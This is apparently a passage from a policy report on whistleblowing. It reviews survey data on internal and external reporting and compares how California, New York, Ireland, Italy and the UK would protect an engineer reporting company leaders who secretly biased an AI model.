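The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) draws on a 2011 survey of American employees, in which 65% of those who had seen misconduct said they had reported it. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct*, only one in six had ever reported to a regulator or another outside body, and 84% of those had tried the company's own procedures first. Only 2% had started outside and never told their employer.

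These figures are fifteen years old, and some respondents were not free to choose where to report first. New York's employer-first rule, for example, had no exceptions at the time.

The SEC's whistleblowers could choose whether to report internally first. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, cites a 2018 SEC figure that 83% of the people who reported to the agency had already raised their concern internally. The figure probably covers only insiders who won an award. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, note that only 47 people received awards in fiscal year 2024, when the SEC received about 24,980 tips. The 120-day grace period in the award rules also encourages people to tell the company first.

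Even with these reservations, there is little sign that employees abandon internal channels once they may report elsewhere. An employer-first rule is therefore less useful than its supporters suggest. If most people tell the company anyway, the rule mainly affects the minority who have a reason not to, such as an engineer whose boss ordered the misconduct. An employer could reply that this minority also includes people acting out of spite or hoping for an award. These figures don't show how large each group is. A better test would compare reports before and after a country let workers choose where to report.

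Employees who see misconduct are far more likely to keep quiet than to go straight to a regulator. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, found that half of those who witnessed misconduct did not report it. Ethisphere sells services to compliance departments, and companies that take part in such surveys may care more about ethics than most. *Rates of Reported Misconduct Sets National Record; Retaliation Has Doubled* (2018), from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found a higher reporting rate in the United States, where 69% of employees said they had reported the misconduct they saw. The gap may come from the surveys' different questions and samples.

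### What companies do with internal reports

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports made to 4,052 organisations in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44% of reports, and the median case took 28 days to close, a week longer than the year before. NAVEX sells reporting systems, and the data come mostly from its customers.

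Organisations do not always act on the reports they confirm. NAVEX found that organisations based in Asia and the Pacific took no action on 24.5% of the reports they had substantiated in 2025. The figure for those based in South America was 18.0%. Some of these cases may have needed no action, for example because the person responsible had already left.

The largest academic study of such records, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), is more encouraging. It analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX and ran from 2004 to 2017 (Welch, *Value of Compliance Data*, 2021). More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7% concerned business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, and only 0.7% concerned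 accounting.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports went on to face fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the sums involved were smaller. This fits better with the explanation that reports alert managers to problems in time to fix them than with the explanation that companies with more reports have more problems.

Stubben and Welch gave figures from an early draft in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five-sixths of the others do. Over the next three years, the more active company had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They also found no evidence that active internal systems led to more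 reports to regulators.

This finding is the best support for the employers' argument that a company can fix a problem quickly if it learns of the problem early. It is still a correlation. The researchers controlled for other differences between companies, but a company that encourages reports may be better run in ways that are hard to measure.

Stubben and Welch also found that, in a subsample of large and medium-sized companies, those with weaker corporate governance used their internal systems less. They measured governance with an index of rules that protect managers from shareholders. This result matters more when leaders are guilty. Managers who are hard to remove may not promote the hotline, or employees may not trust it. Either way, the average benefit may come mostly from companies whose leaders have to answer to somebody, and the engineer may not work for one.

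Stubben and Welch did not see names or the reporters' own words. The records showed whether a reporter alleged that management knew about the problem or took part in it, but "management" could mean anyone from a shift manager to a chief executive. Because the link with fines and lawsuits depends on the total number of reports, a company could look good by handling hundreds of harassment complaints properly while suppressing one about its founder.

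Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested company hotlines from the outside. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, describes the method. Soltes randomly sampled 250 large and medium-sized listed American companies and sent almost all of them four inquiries over two months, about bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. Each company had two weeks to answer.

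One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a dead web link. One of them advertised an anonymous hotline but accepted emails only from company accounts. At another, the employee who answered told Soltes it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an anonymous report. Thirteen per cent of companies openly discouraged anonymity, and those with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so.

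Only about 10% of companies failed to respond in time, which is evidence against the common suspicion that hotlines exist just for show. The quality of the answers varied. In the bribery inquiry, a city councillor who might later influence planning decisions affecting the company had asked to use its car park for a child's school. Of the 46 companies that answered without asking for more details, about half said yes.

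A compliance officer might lose their job for investigating the chief executive, but not for answering a question about a car park. Soltes also worded the inquiries as questions about possible future conduct, partly because the university's lawyers worried about liability if a company spent money on a false report. The test therefore measured whether somebody answered, not how well companies investigate.

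Soltes gives an example of what can go wrong after that point. The forensic audit manager of ADT, a home security company, wrote that before 2014 nobody there adequately investigated fraud allegations made to its hotline. Callers had reported one theft scheme more than seven times over two years. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, but a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. The cause seems to have been poor organisation, with departments that did not communicate with each other. The Wells Fargo case is closer to the engineer's problem. The bank's hotline received numerous reports that staff were creating fraudulent customer accounts, but its officers did not follow up on those reports.

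### When the accused is senior

The clearest recent figures by rank come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The association asked its members to describe the largest case of fraud against an employer that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It used 2,402 of the answers, from 143 countries and territories.

| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
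|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median duration | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Organisation dismissed the fraudster | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Organisation imposed no punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

In the survey, owners and executives who committed fraud went unpunished six times as often as employees who did, and their frauds lasted almost three times as long. This fits the view that internal procedures work less well against powerful people. But most of the senior fraudsters faced consequences, so companies do sometimes act against their leaders.

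Part of the difference in punishment has an innocent explanation. The category includes owners, who are difficult to dismiss from their own companies. Others may have resigned or settled, which would count as neither dismissal nor going unpunished.

The longer duration is also hard to interpret. Colleagues may have known and been afraid to report, or reported without effect. But executives can also override financial controls and hide a fraud so well that nobody notices. ACFE found that frauds by people who bullied or intimidated others were among the longest-lasting, which gives some support to the idea that fear contributes.

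The survey probably understates how often accused leaders escape consequences. It includes only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud, so it would leave out an inquiry that a chief executive shut down after a week. It also covers only fraud that harms the employer, which the other directors have good reason to stop. A hidden bias in an AI model might even help sales for a while, so a board could find it easier to overlook.

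In the survey, 32% of whistleblowers who approached a person instead of using a hotline or other formal mechanism went first to their direct supervisor. After the fraud came to light, someone informed management in 64% of cases but the board of directors in only 25%. Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, and a board does not need to hear about every inflated expense claim. Still, an engineer who reports to a supervisor cannot be sure that the report will reach the directors.

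Organisations with a formal reporting mechanism caught frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. That comparison covers fraudsters of every rank, so it does not show whether the mechanism helps as much when the fraudster is in charge of the people who receive the reports.

Weak punishment can harm an internal reporting channel. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Business Economics*, describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as the researchers believe it usually is in practice. They warn that an internal system can make a company look compliant when misconduct is widespread. A board that saw only the number of reports and closed cases could easily be misled.

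The measured rate of retaliation depends heavily on whether employees or their companies decide what counts. In ECI's 2018 survey, 44% of Americans who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. Jaeger gives a similar figure, 46%, from ECI's 2023 survey of more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries. But NAVEX found that companies substantiated only 16% of the retaliation complaints made through internal channels in 2025, compared with 44% of reports in general.

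These numbers are compatible because one measures what employees believe and the other measures what their employers are willing to confirm. An employee may blame a poor appraisal on a report that the manager had never heard of, which would inflate the survey figure. A company that confirms retaliation admits that its own managers broke the rules and perhaps the law, so it has a motive to find otherwise. The true rate is probably between the two. If the accused manager runs the company, the employer's finding deserves even less weight.

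The ECI rates also combine complaints about colleagues with complaints about executives, and the surveys define misconduct very broadly. In ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023), the share of employees who had seen misconduct in the past year ranged from 40% in Japan to 85% in Kenya. Much of it must have been fairly minor, so the engineer cannot use these surveys to judge how dangerous it is to accuse a chief executive of secretly manipulating a product.

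Directors often stay silent too. According to the 2024 edition of EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members had decided not to report a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Four in ten board members had experienced or witnessed retaliation for reporting. Directors may come across more problems than employees do, but many evidently feel the same pressure as staff, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes an independent director will take on the chief executive.

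None of these figures isolates reports against chief executives. The ACFE survey comes closest, but it groups chief executives with owners and other executives, and it counts frauds rather than reports. The Barclays case shows that a chief executive can interfere with an internal channel, but not how often this happens. The claim that internal channels fail when the accused is at the top therefore depends mostly on reasoning about motives, with some support from the data on rank. That reasoning is strong, but it does not support a percentage estimate of how often the channels fail.

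### Whether regulators do better

The SEC has shown that a regulator can use insiders' information against large companies. Beri and Baker report that its whistleblower programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In 2024, the SEC received 24,980 tips and made 47 awards. Awards often relate to tips from earlier years, and a tip can be useful without earning an award, so these figures don't show what share of tips the SEC ignores. But the SEC clearly has to sort through many reports, and the engineer's could wait a long time.

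Criminal cases in the ACFE survey show more directly what authorities do. Organisations referred 54% of frauds to law enforcement. Prosecutors declined to pursue 14% of the referred cases, and 72% ended in a guilty plea, a no-contest plea or a conviction at trial. This conviction rate is high, but a professional had already investigated the cases before the authorities received them. Authorities have much more work to do when an employee comes to them alone with a few documents.

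The same data weaken the argument that companies can be left to refer cases to the authorities themselves. The share of cases that organisations referred has fallen from 69% in the 2008 edition of the survey to its lowest level in ten editions. Among organisations that did not refer a case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason, and a chief executive who is personally guilty has a stronger reason to avoid a referral.

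The survey also shows that simple comparisons of channels can be misleading. Frauds first detected by law enforcement had lasted a median of 24 months, compared with 12 months for those uncovered by a tip. The police may have found the frauds that everyone inside the organisation had missed or concealed. Those would have lasted longer whoever found them, so the difference does not mean that the police are slow. Similarly, a regulator might have a lower success rate than a company hotline simply because people bring it harder cases.

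European evidence on results is thinner. For its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, the European Economic and Social Committee consulted 84 organisations in early 2026. It held meetings about Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania, and collected 40 questionnaires, including thirteen from public authorities and only four from business and employers' organisations. Two-thirds of the respondents had worked on whistleblowing cases under the new rules, which makes their views useful, but a consultation of this size cannot measure how often a report to an authority succeeds. To measure that, each country would need to publish how many external reports led to an investigation, how many of those investigations confirmed the breach, and how senior the accused were.

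AI regulators have no comparable record yet. California's Attorney General does not have to publish the first figures on SB 53 disclosures until January 2027. The survey of frontier lab staff that Ganz and Koch cite found little confidence in the government, but it measured what staff expect, not how regulators perform. Those expectations matter because an employee who thinks a regulator will do nothing has little reason to risk reporting to it.

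### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wrote their study to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI, but they did not limit it to AI cases. They randomly sampled 30 people from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, and spent one and a half to three hours researching most of them. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. About three-quarters are American, and many involve government agencies or companies with more than 10,000 staff.

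Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation and half outside. By their last report, at least 25 had gone outside. Beri and Baker note that earlier research found the same shift from internal to external recipients. This shift suggests that many whistleblowers go to a regulator or the press because something went wrong inside, not because they disliked their employer's channel from the start.

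At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, and the sources are unclear about three more. At least six lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. The episode damaged the careers of between 13 and 17 people, although a few did better afterwards. These totals do not show whether the retaliation followed the internal report or the external one. If it mostly followed internal reports, the engineer would have a reason to go to the regulator first. The study also does not divide the cases by the rank of the accused.

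With only 30 cases, a result of 50% could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction by chance. The selection of cases is a bigger problem, because all of them became famous, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only people who got the information out.

The list therefore omits two kinds of case. In the first, the engineer tells the compliance officer, who persuades the chief executive to withdraw the model, and everyone keeps their job. No journalist would write about it, and leaving out such cases makes internal channels look worse than they are. In the second, the engineer raises the matter, gets a warning about loyalty and gives up. That case would not make the list either, and its absence makes internal channels look better than they are. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect. Hotline records include some of the quiet successes, but they miss people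 who never wrote anything down.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample are known to have sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Famous whistleblowers are by definition people whose names came out, so these figures are weak evidence of how many whistleblowers would prefer to stay anonymous or how well a regulator could protect them.

The evidence about what discouraged people from reporting is more useful, because Beri and Baker looked for it even among people who eventually came forward. At least 13 of them had feared retaliation, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The true numbers could be about twice as high, since the sources often did not cover the question. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people who are still deciding whether to report, accept anonymous reports, and have enough staff to handle the reports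 it receives. They also favour paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because AI staff may be giving up very well-paid careers.

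## The same case under five laws, and where the views part

An AI whistleblower office that advised people before they reported, as Beri and Baker recommend, would first have to ask where they work. The table gives the engineer's legal position in five cities as of December 2026. It assumes that the engineer has a local employment contract and is reporting on a subject the law covers. For San Francisco, it also assumes that the engineer is a covered employee.

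| Place of work | Must the engineer tell the employer first? | Does the leaders' involvement excuse that? | Who can receive the report now? | When does the law protect going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No | No excuse needed | California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Never, under SB 53 or section 1102.5 |
| New York | Yes, a supervisor | Usually, if the engineer reasonably believes that the supervisor knows and will not correct the problem | New York's Attorney General, through an online portal | Never, under section 740 |
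| Dublin | No | No excuse needed | The EU's AI Office, an Irish prescribed regulator or the Protected Disclosures Commissioner | Broadly on the directive's conditions: an authority failed to act, the public is in danger, or a report to an authority would risk retaliation or probably fail |
| Milan | Yes, unless a condition applies | Usually, because the engineer can expect retaliation or a poor investigation | The anti-corruption authority, ANAC, or the AI Office | On conditions similar to Dublin's |
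| London | No, for a report to a prescribed regulator | No excuse needed, though it helps with the press | A regulator that depends on the subject, because none covers AI as such | If one of three conditions applies or the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious, and the disclosure is reasonable |

### Two American attorneys general

In San Francisco, the leaders' guilt does not change whom the engineer may tell, but it can make the danger harder to report. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks, thefts and some other crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the definition leaves out a cyberattack or theft that a person directed, however large. A danger could therefore fall outside the law because the chief executive ordered it. The definition also covers a model that evades the control of its developer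 or user. A secretly biased model arguably evades its users' control, but the company would answer that the model behaved as its developer intended.

This is another reason for the engineer to also report a breach of the act, such as a false statement by the company about catastrophic risk.

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. The appeal covers any worker with inside knowledge, and they can report anonymously through the office's whistleblower portal, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James can already bring civil cases over fraud, hacking, privacy and careless data security. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the state's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report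 incidents quickly.

In November, James announced an AI unit to lead that work. The unit will also give technical help to investigations across her office, as StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports. A separate office in the state's Department of Financial Services registers the developers and will oversee their incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

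James invites workers to come straight to her, but her invitation did not change the duty under section 740 of the Labor Law to notify a supervisor first. The engineer with the written instructions can rely on the chief executive's knowledge. The second engineer, who has seen only the model's slanted answers, could honestly accept the invitation and turn out to have no protection. Filing anonymously would help only if many people could have noticed the bias.

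New York's law is broader in other ways. The Institute notes that it protects contractors, which California's does not, and covers a danger of significant harm to even one person. A contractor who tests models for dangerous behaviour might be better off in New York than in California, provided they know they have a duty to tell a supervisor.

### One European tool, two national laws

The engineers in Dublin and Milan can both write to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its online tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to such a developer. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which the office can ask follow-up questions without learning the whistleblower's name. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower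 Tool*, the office should confirm receipt within seven working days and tell the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case. The office's deadlines for feedback match the directive's.

Workers need to pick the right form because the AI Office's other two complaint routes require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. One is for complaints about certain AI systems, and the other is for companies that build products on another company's model.

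Until 2 August 2026, the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic legal protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, now applies the whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The EU amended the act in July and postponed its main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, did not change Article 87 or its starting date.

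The tool accepts a wider range of concerns than Article 87 covers. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, explains that the office can assess a concern and give feedback whether or not anyone has broken the law. Article 87 refers only to infringements, so a worker who knowingly reports a lawful danger may have no protection. The engineer should therefore name a rule the company may have broken. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and a company that hid a training run from its users may well have left it out of that documentation too.

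The directive protects reports to EU bodies under the same conditions as reports to national authorities. But protection against dismissal still comes mainly from national law, so the same report can have different consequences in Ireland and Italy. Ireland does not require workers to tell their employer before going to an authority, while Italy still allows external reports only under certain conditions, as Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026* confirms.

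An Italian company could argue that an engineer who wrote to the AI Office without meeting one of those conditions has no protection. The engineer would reply that Article 87 applies the directive, which lets workers choose whether to report internally first. That is a good argument, but the engineer has little reason to become the test case, because the risk of retaliation is an easy condition to meet.

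In Milan, the engineer could also bypass the employer without relying on the leaders' involvement, because a defective internal channel is itself grounds for going to ANAC. A company must consult trade union representatives before it sets up a channel, according to CMS's *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in Italy*. If the company skipped that step, the engineer could argue that the channel was defective and report externally without accusing anyone. A judge might find this argument too technical, so it is best used as a fallback.

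Wemoral's *Italian whistleblower protection law "Decreto Legislativo 24/2023"*, a vendor's guide, lists much the same grounds for going to the press as the directive does. They include cases where an external report would lead to retaliation or "get buried".

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be slow to bring breaches of the AI Act under their whistleblower laws. A delay would matter less in Dublin, because Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers breaches of almost any legal obligation. The act, amended in 2022 to implement the directive, lets the engineer go to the regulator prescribed for the subject or, if it is unclear which regulator that is, to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who can pass the report on. As in the UK, a worker who reports externally must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, so the second engineer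 should leave out any guess about who ordered the bias.

### No AI regulator in London

The UK prescribes regulators by subject, and AI is not a listed subject. The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014 includes the Competition and Markets Authority for matters that harm consumers and the Information Commissioner for data protection. The engineer could tell the Competition and Markets Authority about a model that slants its advice to consumers, but no regulator on the list obviously covers slanted advice to companies. The order also lists members of the House of Commons for any subject that appears on it, so the engineer could write to an MP on the same terms as to a regulator, although an MP can only ask questions and cannot seize training records.

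The AI Office is not on the British list. If the company sells its model in the EU, an engineer in London can use the office's tool, but British law would subject the report to the same conditions as a disclosure to a newspaper. An engineer in San Francisco has a similar problem, because the AI Office is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority. Someone who helps train a model in California for sale in Europe may therefore be unable to report safely to the best-equipped regulator under their own name.

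### If the engineer told the company first

Now suppose the engineer trusted the internal channel. On Monday they gave the compliance officer a memo naming the chief executive and the head of post-training, and by Wednesday both had read it. In all five cities the engineer can still go to an authority, but the memo affects their legal position differently in each.

In San Francisco, SB 53 may not protect the memo, because the compliance officer may not be a permitted recipient. Section 1102.5 would protect it only if it reported lawbreaking. A call to the Attorney General the same day would put a more clearly protected report on record before the company reacted.

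The memo satisfies New York's duty to notify only if the compliance officer counts as a supervisor. The officer's status may no longer matter, because the engineer now has evidence that the chief executive knows. Any reply showing that the chief executive read the memo is worth keeping.

In Dublin, the engineer can go to the AI Office at once despite the memo. In Milan, the leak strengthens the engineer's case for reporting outside because it makes the risk of retaliation much easier to demonstrate. The leak may also break the law. ANAC can fine organisations between €10,000 and €50,000 for breaches such as retaliation or lost confidentiality, according to Baker McKenzie's *Italy EU Directive on Whistleblowing Implemented*. A fine of that size would have little effect on a large AI developer.

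London is the only one of the five places where the failed internal report clearly helps the whistleblower qualify for protection when going to the press. The report meets one of section 43G's three conditions, but the disclosure to the press must still be reasonable.

The practical losses are much the same everywhere. The leaders know who complained, and later confidentiality can't undo that. The engineer could still use New York's portal or the AI Office's tool without giving a name, but the leaders would guess who had written. They could also retrain the model, delete the instructions and cut off the engineer's access to the files, calling it a security precaution.

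A regulator with strong powers can limit the damage if it moves quickly. Where the same company develops both the model and the product built on it, the July amendments generally allow the AI Office to order the company to keep relevant data and documents. The Office can also inspect and seal business premises. The text on EUR-Lex requires it to inform the national authority before an inspection, but does not require it to warn the company. These powers weaken the argument that an engineer in Dublin must go to the press because a regulator could not secure the evidence. But a preservation order cannot bring back files that the leaders deleted on Wednesday, and inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, while the training records may be in California.

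The memo does help the whistleblower on one point in a later lawsuit. Employers often defend a dismissal by claiming that whoever made the decision didn't know about the report. A dated memo that reached the chief executive rules that out, so the company would have to defend the dismissal on other grounds.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

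In that kind of dispute, SB 53's burden of proof would help a covered engineer, who could also ask for a temporary court order. But under the text on FindLaw, such an order cannot stop the company from dismissing the engineer for unrelated conduct, so both sides would start arguing about the real reason for the dismissal almost immediately.

The leaders may also pressure the engineer's family. The Institute observes that spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI, and SB 53, unlike the EU directive, does not protect relatives. An engineer who wants to give the company a chance to act should therefore also report to a regulator on the same day, wherever the law allows this without the engineer having to qualify for an exception.

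### Whether accusing the leaders should be enough

New York and Italy require a reason for skipping the employer, while California and Ireland do not. Employers' organisations worry that without this requirement, anyone with a grudge could name the chief executive and go straight to a regulator. Supporters of letting whistleblowers choose where to report reply that guilty leaders are well placed to hide the facts that would justify an exception.

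A law that let workers skip the employer whenever they accused a leader would be a poor compromise, because it would reward the accusation itself. To get protection, the second engineer would have to name the chief executive without any evidence that the chief executive was involved. Under free choice, the same engineer can hand over the model's answers without accusing anyone, which is also fairer to innocent executives.

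The surveys give some support to letting workers choose where to report, but they cannot show how many external accusations are malicious or how many workers keep quiet because they doubt that an exception applies.

New York could provide a useful test, because its exceptions date only from January 2022. Researchers could compare reports made to public bodies before and after that date, counting how many of them accused senior managers and how many of those the authorities confirmed. The authorities would first have to publish the rank of the people accused. Researchers would also need to compare New York with a state that left its law unchanged, because New York widened other parts of its law at the same time. If easier access brought many more unfounded accusations and hardly any more confirmed ones, the employers would have a strong case.

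### Whether a founder-controlled board can be trusted

Supporters of an independent internal channel would send the engineer's report to directors the chief executive cannot dismiss. Skeptics doubt that such directors exist at a company whose founders control most of the votes.

The evidence from known cases is mixed. Barclays' directors acted against their chief executive, while most of the OpenAI directors who removed theirs soon lost their seats. The two sides disagree about whether directors can enforce a decision against a founder whom investors and staff want to keep, which formal independence does not settle. Anthropic's trust looks better on paper than most arrangements, but only a serious dispute would show how well it works.

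Outside auditors could improve the evidence by checking each year how many complaints accused a founder or senior executive, how soon independent directors saw them and what the directors did. SB 53's quarterly sharing should already produce some of this information. The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which a board disciplined a controlling founder and was still in office a year later.

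None of the five laws expressly requires the engineer to try the board before going to an authority. That is the right choice, because so little is known about how boards handle reports that implicate company leaders. An engineer with good reason to trust a particular director can still write to them, preferably after giving a regulator a copy of the evidence.

### When the regulator lacks expertise, power or independence

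Some people want whistleblowers to have wider access to the press because they doubt regulators can deal with AI. The strength of this argument depends on what the regulator lacks.

Regulators can hire experts, as New York is trying to do with its new unit. The AI Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors. The July amendments entitle it to "adequate resources", although the amount still depends on the EU's normal budget procedure. Skilled staff are scarce in government. StateScoop cites a November report by an association of state chief information officers, in which 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. That report covers how states manage AI in their own governments, so it is only indirect evidence about attorneys general who investigate developers.

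Most newsrooms would find the engineer's training data at least as hard to read. A lack of expertise is a reason for the engineer to explain the evidence carefully, and perhaps bring in an outside specialist, before going public.

A regulator's lack of power is a better reason. In California, even an excellent report about a lawful danger might achieve nothing. The EU's AI Office has much more power. It can demand documents, get access to models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the office and the national authorities started enforcing the act only on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), so it is too early to tell how the office uses these powers.

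The American states could also lose some of their power. StateScoop reports that state lawmakers are fighting a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a bill, the engineers in San Francisco and New York might still be able to report to an attorney general, but the attorney general could do much less about what they reported.

A regulator with experts and strong powers may still be reluctant to use them. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The July amendments let it run a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers can test new systems under supervision. It could therefore be helping a company with one product while investigating another. This is a reason to want a second authority, though it does not prove bias. The amendments provide a modest check by letting a national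 authority ask the office to look into a system that only the office may supervise, if the authority has good grounds to suspect a breach. The office must reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

Regulators could settle part of this argument by publishing how many of the reports they receive lead to a demand for documents, how long that takes, and how the cases against senior leaders end. Researchers could also adapt Soltes' test of company hotlines by sending the new AI portals a set of technical questions. The answers would measure expertise, but the only good evidence that a regulator is willing to confront a powerful company would be a series of cases in which it had done so.

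Until such evidence exists, a conditional route to the press, like the EU directive's, makes sense where no available authority can act or be trusted to act. A general right to skip a capable regulator is harder to justify. California and New York protect neither kind of disclosure, even though Congress might cut back their attorneys general's powers over AI.
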